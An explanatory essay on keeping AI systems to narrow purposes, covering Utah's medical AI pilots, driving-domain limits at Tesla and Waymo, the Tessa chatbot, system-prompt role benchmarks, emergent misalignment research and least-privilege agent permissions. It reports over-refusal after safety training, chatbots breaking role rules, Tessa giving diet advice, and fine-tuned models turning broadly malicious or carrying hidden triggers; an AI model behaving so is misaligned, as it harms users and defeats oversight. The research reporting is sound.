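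The limits are legally binding. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), exempts Nolla from certain licensing rules only for the services in its proposal. It also forbids the company to sell patients' data or to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Any addition to the proposal would need a written amendment signed by all the parties. The purpose could therefore widen only with the state's knowledge, whereas an unregulated app might expand its use of data without it.

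The agreement says it is not an "endorsement or approval" by Utah of Nolla's use of AI, and it bars the company from implying otherwise in its advertising. Patients who read in the news that Utah had approved the pilot might still conclude that officials had found the AI safe, when the state had agreed to let the company test whether it was safe, under supervision.

### Relying on the regulator

Few patients could judge whether 87.2% sensitivity is good enough or whether 500 acne cases are sufficient. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public is normally in this position and that most research on trustworthy AI overlooks it. In the usual account of trust, a person assesses a system, decides to accept the risk and then acts. Members of the public lack the expertise for the first step. They often do not know an AI system is involved, and may have no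 way to refuse it. Even a well-informed person could not assess every system they encounter.

Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can trust AI only as an institution, by which they mean the rules for AI and the bodies that enforce them. People already trust medicine this way. A patient trusts an unfamiliar doctor in a hospital without checking his exam results, because she assumes someone else has done so and that bad doctors lose their licences. This trust depends on people seeing that organisations face consequences for breaking the rules. Regulators also need documents that outside experts can audit.

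On this view, a narrow purpose helps patients mostly by giving the regulator something definite to test. The FDA could check IDx-DR against a specific claim about a specific group of patients, which it could not have done for a program that offered to help with health in general.

But people then have to judge the regulator, which may be no easier, as Singaporeans' misplaced confidence in TraceTogether suggests. Under Jacovi and colleagues' causal account, a patient who relies on the FDA is warranted in trusting a device only if the agency would refuse or withdraw authorisation if the device were not good enough. For IDx-DR, the link between the device's quality and the FDA's decision was fairly strong before authorisation, because the trial could have failed. It is weaker afterwards, when the agency depends more on the manufacturer's change protocol and on reports of problems. Epic's early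 sepsis model had no such link, although a patient might reasonably have assumed that a hospital would use only software that someone had checked.

Authorities can also disagree. In January 2026 Utah let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would put the error rate for that class below about 1.2%. But in an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late and urged the state to suspend the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board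 Concerns* (2026) replied the next day that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it started. For the acne pilot, the director of the state's AI office said that board members had helped develop the plan.

The dispute matters for Knowles and Richards's argument because the two bodies have different jobs. The board's job is to protect patients from bad doctors. The AI office must also protect the public, but Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists fostering innovation among the office's other objectives. The office cannot grant an exemption without the agency that regulates the industry, which is some protection. A patient who trusts "the state" would still have to know which part of it had examined the AI and what that part was trying to achieve.

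Medical licensing also complicates the case for narrow purposes. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said of the Doctronic pilot that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. But a doctor's licence covers far more situations than any examination could test. Patients accept this because doctors train for years under supervision and regulators know a good deal about how people with that training tend to fail. Regulators know much less about how AI systems fail, which is a good reason to authorise them one use at a time for now.

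## Driving systems limited to set roads and conditions

Driving is one job, but it covers so many situations that companies usually automate only part of it. The roads, speeds and other conditions for which they design a system are its operational design domain. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the usual components as types of road, traffic, weather and light, and geographical limits such as the area a company has mapped. Heyn and colleagues (2022) point out in *Setting AI in context* that a given level of safety holds only inside a domain that developers have clearly specified and tested. They add that the industry has no common definition of a domain, which gives companies some freedom to decide what to include.

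Suppose a driverless taxi is allowed to drive only on the mapped streets of one city, in nothing worse than moderate rain. If a passenger asks to go to a village outside the map, the software rejects the trip. If thick fog comes down halfway through a ride across town, the car must detect that visibility is too low and, since nobody is at the wheel, bring itself to a safe stop. A driver assistance system, which steers and brakes but needs a person to watch the road throughout, might keep running in the same fog and leave the driver to switch it off.

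Keeping a driving system from operating in a village outside its set roads is easy because the system can track the car's location. Enforcing a limit on fog is harder, because the sensors and software that must detect when the fog is too thick might fail in it.

### Autopilot's limits in the manual

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. For years Tesla told owners where to use it but let them switch it on elsewhere. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a road near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads like that one, with occasional intersections. But the software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour, according to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reported by PropertyCasualty360 (2017).

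The NTSB investigates accidents but can only make recommendations. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists two that it made to carmakers after Williston. One was to build in a safeguard that stops drivers from using a system in conditions it was not designed for, and the other was to find an effective way to monitor whether drivers are paying attention. The board wanted more than a warning because people are bad at supervising automation for long periods.

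According to Consumer Reports, five other carmakers answered the recommendation on monitoring, but Tesla did not. On the first recommendation, Tesla argued that such limits did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is suitable. IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over 'Inaction' on Safety Upgrades* (2021) reported that the NTSB's chair was still complaining of Tesla's "inaction" in October 2021.

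The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

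NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could work out the time. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023 that closely resembled the Williston crash, a Tesla on a rural highway with cross traffic struck the side of a turning lorry.

The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. An earlier survey supports this. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, asked drivers about several systems by name alone. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

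Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy, as quoted by Teslarati, added checks on drivers who used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still turn the feature on away from those highways. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

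Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads would not prevent every crash. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, September 2026) reports on a Tesla that left an interstate in Missouri with driver assistance engaged. Autopilot was designed for roads like this, so only better driver monitoring or a better system could have helped. Tesla redacted parts of its filing on the crash.

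Nobody knows how often cars crash with Autopilot on. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

Tesla can no longer leave limits on roads and conditions to the driver in all its cars, because its Cybercab has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. Tesla put the Cybercab into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

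### Waymo's mapped area

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its cars do not take passengers outside the areas it has mapped and opened. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must also approve the area, and the public can look up the approved area on a map. In November 2025, the DMV approved an expansion in the north and south of the state, which Waymo describes in its *Advice Letter 0004*.

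Because Waymo owns its cars, it can also tighten the limit for all of them at once. It did so in April 2026, after finding that its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads but not stop. While it worked on a permanent fix, it excluded more of the conditions in which a car might encounter flooding, as Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports.

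Waymo regularly publishes a comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo reports.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
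| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways (motorways). Because crash rates vary within a county and tend to be higher in dense districts, Waymo weights the human rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. For the injury row, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo's own figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

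Waymo has an interest in the result, but it counts crashes using reports that NHTSA requires, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method and an earlier comparison over 56.7 million miles. Waymo also had 92% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The fleet has not yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

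### What the crash figures cannot separate

These results show that the whole service is much safer than human driving on the same streets, but not how much of that safety comes from limiting it to set roads and conditions. Matching the areas removes any advantage Waymo might have gained by choosing easy roads, but the limit has other advantages. The company can map and test a restricted area in detail, and it can suspend service in a storm while some people keep driving. The human mileage data are also annual averages that cannot be adjusted for the time of day.

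The cars differ from ordinary ones in many other ways. They have sensors facing in every direction, the software does not drink or get tired, and staff can advise a car remotely in confusing situations. The data reflect the combined effect of these features and the limit on roads and conditions. To isolate the limit's effect, researchers would have to run the same cars outside their domain, which could be dangerous, or restrict human drivers to the same streets, hours and weather. They have come closest to isolating the effect of vehicle age. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims when compared only with people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

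A crash involving a rival service is a reason not to give the limit too much credit. Cruise, owned by General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in a restricted part of San Francisco under a DMV permit. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month. One crash is weak evidence of Cruise's overall crash rate, but the car made this serious mistake inside its permitted area.

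### Adding cities and freeways

Waymo's safety record on city streets has held up as the service has grown. It reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers after about 170 million miles, 94% fewer by March 2026 and 95% fewer by June. The March and June figures imply that it had no additional serious crashes over about 50 million miles, although Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report.

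Results in the newer cities are also good. In Atlanta, where Waymo has driven only 8.6 million miles, it had 87% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, compared with 71% fewer in Phoenix, where it has driven most. Much of the variation comes from the human crash rate, which ranged from about 2 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to nearly 7 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate was between 0.5 and 0.9 in every city.

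Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that the company began offering freeway rides to some passengers in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones six times in April 2026, and that seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active work lanes in May. Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software within two weeks and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

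Despite the fix, three cars entered another closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day one tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their use there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states as well. Later that month it issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

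Like the fog, a closed lane is a condition the car has to recognise for itself, since it can appear overnight on a road the map allows. The limit still proved useful, because the company and the state could withdraw freeways and leave the city service running. But the crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes these incidents. It also excludes dangerous behaviour that injures nobody. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA also opened an inquiry in November into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses.

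### Trust among riders and everyone else

The American public is much warier of driverless cars than one would expect from the crash figures. In a survey published in February 2025 by the motoring organisation AAA, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. The share who were afraid had risen from 55% to 68% two years earlier. AAA's Greg Brannon linked that rise to crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on the technology already in their cars. If he is right, failures of driver assistance made people more afraid of driverless cars, a different product with different limits.

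Many people do ride, however. Waymo said in late 2025 that it was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News. People who choose a driverless taxi were probably already less worried, so simply comparing riders with non-riders would exaggerate how much riding reduces worry. Xu, Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem in *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (2018) by questioning the same 300 students before and after a trip in an automated test car. The students reported more trust afterwards. Encountering automated cars on the street may have a similar effect. In a 2017 survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, those who had done so expected more safety benefits from the cars than those who had not.

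An uneventful ride is very weak evidence of safety. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, an injury crash would happen about once every 265,000 miles, and at Waymo's rate, about once every 1.5 million. Someone who took a five-mile trip every day for a year would have less than a 1% chance of being in such a crash at either rate, so they could hardly tell a very safe service from an ordinary one. Riders do learn whether the car brakes smoothly or hesitates at junctions, and they may be judging that instead. On Jacovi and colleagues' causal account, trust in the car's crash record is mostly unwarranted when it comes from such rides, even though the record is good.

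There is less evidence on whether people respond to the limit itself, and some of it is discouraging. General Motors' Super Cruise, a driver assistance system, works only on mapped highways and uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road, much as the NTSB had recommended. In a 2022 IIHS survey of regular users, 53% of those with Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of those with Autopilot. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may explain the difference, but even with an enforced limit, about half of its users did not understand that they still had to drive.

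## Chatbots told to keep to one subject

A driving system can check its location against a map before it accepts a trip. Chatbots have no equivalent check, because people can type whatever they like, so a company that wants to keep one on a single subject has to limit it in some other way. The makers of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, at first did this by writing its replies in advance.

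### Tessa's scripted version

Researchers at several universities developed Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. It ran on software from X2AI, later renamed Cass. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa led women aged 18 to 30 through an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as media images, exercise and critical comments.

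Some prepared replies were badly wrong for the comments they answered. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when she was underweight, and the scripted reply praised her for remembering a time when she felt confident. The team found such cases by reading 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. It replaced much of the praise with neutral wording and used an algorithm that detected a comment's tone to choose between prepared replies. By March 2020 the team had made many such changes, and it found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments it reviewed from then on.

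*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that because of this algorithm, Tessa was never truly rule-based. Still, the algorithm could only select replies that people had written, although it could pick an unsuitable one.

A randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), tested the scripted version of Tessa on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. According to MDedge, 352 were given access to Tessa and 348 were put on a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more in the Tessa group, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months. Overall eating disorder symptoms also improved more at three months, but not at six. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women accepted thinness as an ideal. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.4 times as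 high with Tessa at three months and 2.1 times as high at six.

The women on the waiting list received no programme, so the trial can't show whether Tessa worked better than a website with the same material would have. Still, few chatbots are supported by this much evidence.

### The upgrade and the diet advice

In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies, as Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports. The next spring, NEDA decided to close its long-running helpline and promoted Tessa as a "meaningful prevention resource". Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa in May 2023. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse.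 Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline less than a day later, on 30 May.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it, but Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA and Cass had also been warned earlier, in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this advice came from the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team wrote it.

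If both are right, someone had changed the script without the designers' knowledge. The fixed replies enforced a limit on users, whose messages could not make the program write anything new. They did not restrict Cass, which could edit the script or replace the whole method.

Cass's upgrade was close to an unplanned version of the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues propose for testing whether trust is warranted. It removed the limit but left the name and the declared purpose as they were. Nobody measured users' trust before and after, but NEDA, the charity that had paid for Tessa, says it went on recommending the chatbot because it did not know that anything had changed. A woman who used Tessa in May 2023 because of the trial would have been relying on evidence about a different program. Her trust would have been reasonable given what she knew, but not warranted on the causal account,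 because it would have stayed the same when an untested system replaced the tested one.

Tessa's behaviour did eventually lead NEDA to stop trusting it, but only because Maxwell recognised the advice as dangerous and published it. A user who was ill might have followed it instead. If Cass had been required to announce the change and repeat some of the testing, NEDA would have had a reason to reconsider its trust before anyone received the advice.

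### Instructions, filters and approved documents

Researchers still build scripted chatbots. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, tested one for people awaiting treatment for an eating disorder. But most new single-subject chatbots are general-purpose models given written instructions, called a system prompt, that the user normally does not see.

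A clinic could set up an appointments chatbot this way in an afternoon. Its system prompt might state the chatbot's role, list what it should help with and what it should decline, supply a standard reply for other requests, and give a few examples. The model receives these instructions with the patient's message and bases its answer on both. Developers train models to give such instructions priority, and the models usually follow them. But the model can still do algebra or discuss medication, and nothing outside it enforces the prompt's limits.

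A filter is a separate program that checks the patient's message, the model's draft answer, or both, and blocks whatever it classifies as off-topic. The limit is enforced because the filter runs regardless of what the model generates. However, many filters are themselves AI models, and they sometimes let off-topic text through or block relevant text. The clinic could make the limit stricter by replacing free text with a menu of buttons, but this would turn away patients whose problem is not on the menu.

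Companies also give chatbots an approved set of documents, such as the clinic's opening hours and cancellation policy. Usually a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, along with an instruction to answer only from them. That instruction is again a request, because the model keeps everything it learned in training and may fill a gap in the documents with something else. If the program instead displayed the passages word for word, or stopped when the search found nothing, ordinary code would enforce the limit. (Limits on what a chatbot can do, such as changing a booking, work differently from limits on what it can write about.)

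Patients can see almost none of this. They can ask the chatbot to do algebra and see whether it declines, but they can't tell whether a filter or only an instruction made it decline. The clinic could also rewrite the instructions or switch to a cheaper model overnight and keep the chatbot's name, much as Cass did with Tessa.

### How well models keep to an assigned role

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably instructions alone keep a model to its role. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose chatbots, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments, and ran each on many models. They tested whether the chatbots accepted questions within their roles and declined the rest.

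For each role, an AI model drafted 50 questions that the chatbot should answer, and three people checked that the questions fit the role. The off-topic questions were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Lei and colleagues also tested versions of these off-topic questions disguised to look relevant.

The overall score combines the acceptance rate *A* for questions within the role with the refusal rate *R*, averaged over ordinary and disguised off-topic questions. It is the harmonic mean, 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), which is low if either rate is low. A chatbot that refused everything would score zero, and so would one that answered everything. These are some of the results in English:

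| Model | Accepted questions within its role | Declined ordinary off-topic questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 60.1 |
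| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 23.8 |

Lei and colleagues call all the open-weight models they tested highly unsafe for such roles, but that verdict depends heavily on the disguised questions. Qwen-3 declined over 99% of ordinary off-topic questions but only 29% of disguised ones. A clinic whose patients are not trying to mislead its chatbot would care more about the ordinary questions, and the best models handled those well. The cheaper models are a bigger worry. Given the same instructions, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than nine in ten off-topic questions, while GPT-4o mini turned away about a third of the people it was supposed to help.

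Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the system prompt after each question, Llama-3.3 declined 98% of ordinary off-topic questions instead of 70%, and still accepted nearly all the questions within its role. The same reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of questions within its role from 97% to 57%. A company that changed models without retesting its prompt could therefore end up with a chatbot that answered off-topic questions or refused questions it was meant to answer.

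A chatbot that answers an exam question at a clinic's expense does little harm, but Lei and colleagues reply that a model that cannot recognise obviously off-topic questions should not be trusted with more complicated policies. That is reasonable, but doing well on OffTopicEval is a much weaker reason to trust a model than doing badly is to distrust it, because a model can decline algebra questions and still handle its own subject badly. Tessa's harmful replies were about food and weight, which an eating disorders chatbot has to discuss, so a perfect score would not have ruled them out.

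A newer study, *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), examines whether models follow rules within a role. It gave models roles such as tutor, financial adviser and job interviewer, each with four principles to follow. Another AI model then played users with ordinary motives, such as a student with an assignment due in an hour. As a tutor, Qwen3-32B was instructed to guide students with hints, but it gave away a complete solution or final answer at least once in about 84% of conversations. As an interviewer, it clearly broke the rules on structured assessment in 81%.

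The program deliberately looked for users likely to cause a breach and returned to situations that had already caused one, so those percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. Ghate and colleagues found that breaches were concentrated where the role required the model to withhold help that the user wanted. They suspect that models follow instructions least reliably when the instructions conflict with habits from training. In the role of a menacing game character, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B often carried on after a player signalled discomfort, while Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to make the opposite mistake and drop the character.

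Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well follow instructions better. But *ScopeBench* (2026), a pilot test of AI agents, found that more capable models were not necessarily better at keeping to a stated boundary.

### Training a model to refuse, or removing what it knows

If instructions don't reliably keep a model to one subject, a developer might try to narrow the model itself, for example by training it to refuse everything outside that subject. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) defines the goal as rejecting irrelevant queries and accepting relevant ones, without getting worse at the relevant tasks.

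Refusals can spread well beyond the subject of the training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports on models trained to refuse harmful political prompts. In the strongest version, unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but wrongful refusals on XSTest, which checks whether models reject harmless requests, rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent safety gain may have come from refusing almost everything. Training on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts cut wrongful refusals of the harmless prompts from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%.

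A model trained to refuse certain requests probably still has the abilities needed to fulfil them. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines whether developers could produce a model without those abilities, either by training it on one subject from the start or by cutting down a general model.

Michaud and colleagues studied training from scratch with an artificial puzzle. A small neural network is given a string of ones and zeros and must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four easy versions each involve four positions, and a hard version combines all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard versions together, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, but none of the 40 trained on the hard version alone did. The networks seem to build the hard skill from the easy ones.

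This may help explain why general models do well at specialised work, including the medical questions on which they beat dedicated clinical tools. But Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle is contrived, and point out that nobody needs to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text.

The researchers cut down a general model by pruning, which meant removing parts of the network that seemed unimportant for the chosen task and then retraining the rest. In networks trained on two separate groups of puzzles, the skills often overlapped, so a network pruned to keep one could sometimes recover part of the other after a little more training. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed the network to use fewer neurons, they could remove the unwanted skill completely in that small example.

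Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. This took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But after retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently had no distinct "Python" section. They showed that a specialised model can be smaller, but did not test whether the pruned language models had lost their abilities outside Python.

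### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies more often specialise a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples from one field. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that this can change a model's behaviour far outside that field. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's group named this "emergent misalignment".

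Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other fields. When a user asked the model trained on bad car maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Training on good advice in the same fields did not have this effect, so the cause was the bad examples and not the narrow subject.

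Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model and found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters in the text the model had learned from. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. This suggests that training on bad advice strengthened a general tendency to write like a malicious character, rather than only teaching the model wrong facts about cars.

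A few hundred good examples seemed to reverse the damage, but later work suggests that such a repair can be superficial. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on the insecure code and retrained them on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models then passed the usual tests but still gave harmful answers when asked to format a reply as Python text. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, but about 9% of its answers were harmful when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

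In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how robust the phenomenon is. They reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B using risky financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice appeared both to correct the model and to protect it against further training on bad advice. The protection disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. They tested only one model, but their result suggests that length and format can affect these experiments as much as the quality of the advice.

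Nobody has yet found a reliable way to stop bad training examples in one subject from affecting a model's behavior in others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success from adding a stage of training before the model was trained on the risky advice. In one version, the share of harmful answers fell from 41% to 17% outside the subject of the advice and from 49% to 21% within it.

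These experiments used deliberately bad data, and a company that fine-tunes a model on carefully checked answers faces less risk. But a clinic might train its chatbot on years of staff emails without noticing that some contain bad advice. Standard safety tests could miss the resulting problem if it appeared only when the chatbot received messages resembling those emails, as patients' messages would. The clinic would need to test the chatbot on realistic patient questions as well as general ones, and repeat the tests after each round of training.

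## AI agents with restricted tools and permissions

Companies have more control over what an agent does than over what a chatbot writes about. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email, files or payments. A payment passes through ordinary software, which can block it whatever the model writes.

The main rule for setting such restrictions is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that every program and user work with the fewest privileges the job requires, which they called the principle of least privilege. In their view, the principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

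Organisations often ignore the principle of least privilege, which is to give a system only the permissions its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The paper gives the example of a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open problem reports. The token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them in every project the user can access.

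Experts and governments agree widely that agents should follow the principle of least privilege. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society, includes a companion report on agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list least privilege first among ten principles. They want developers to tie an agent's permissions to its current task, and any extension to require explicit authorisation. The organisations that use agents should decide which extensions need fresh approval, and cloud companies should provide isolated environments to run agents in. Official guidance in Singapore and China already recommends least privilege for agents, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet an enforceable regulation.

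### Where to set a limit

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend deciding whether an agent has permission each time it tries to use a tool, instead of once at the start. Suppose a small business has an assistant that reads its invoices and pays them. The software around the model can restrict it at five levels:

- It can leave tools off the list that it gives the model. An assistant that only pays bills does not need a tool for deleting files.
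- It can control when a tool works, for instance by refusing payments until the owner has approved the invoice.
- It can check the arguments, which are the details the model fills in when it calls a tool. For a payment these include the payee and the amount.
- It can reduce the data that come back. The bank's tool could report whether the business has paid an invoice without returning the full statement.
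- It can restrict what the assistant passes on. If another agent helps to read an invoice, that agent should get access to the one document and no access to the bank account.

A check on each call can still miss a series of calls that do harm together. If the software rejects any payment above £500 but keeps no running total, the assistant could spend £40,000 in a day by making 80 payments of £500. Surapani and colleagues consider the lack of limits on accumulated actions one of the main gaps in current systems.

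### A £500 cap on a £40,000 account

Suppose the business keeps £40,000 in its account. One version of the assistant can pay any amount to anyone. The bank lets another version pay at most £500 a day in total, and only to suppliers on a list the owner controls.

Nobody knows how often the assistant will make a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that it sends at least one wrong payment on a given day. With full access, it could lose £40,000 in a day, so the expected daily loss could be as high as £40,000 × *p*. The owner needs good evidence that *p* is tiny before accepting that risk. With the cap, the daily loss cannot exceed £500 even if *p* is 1.

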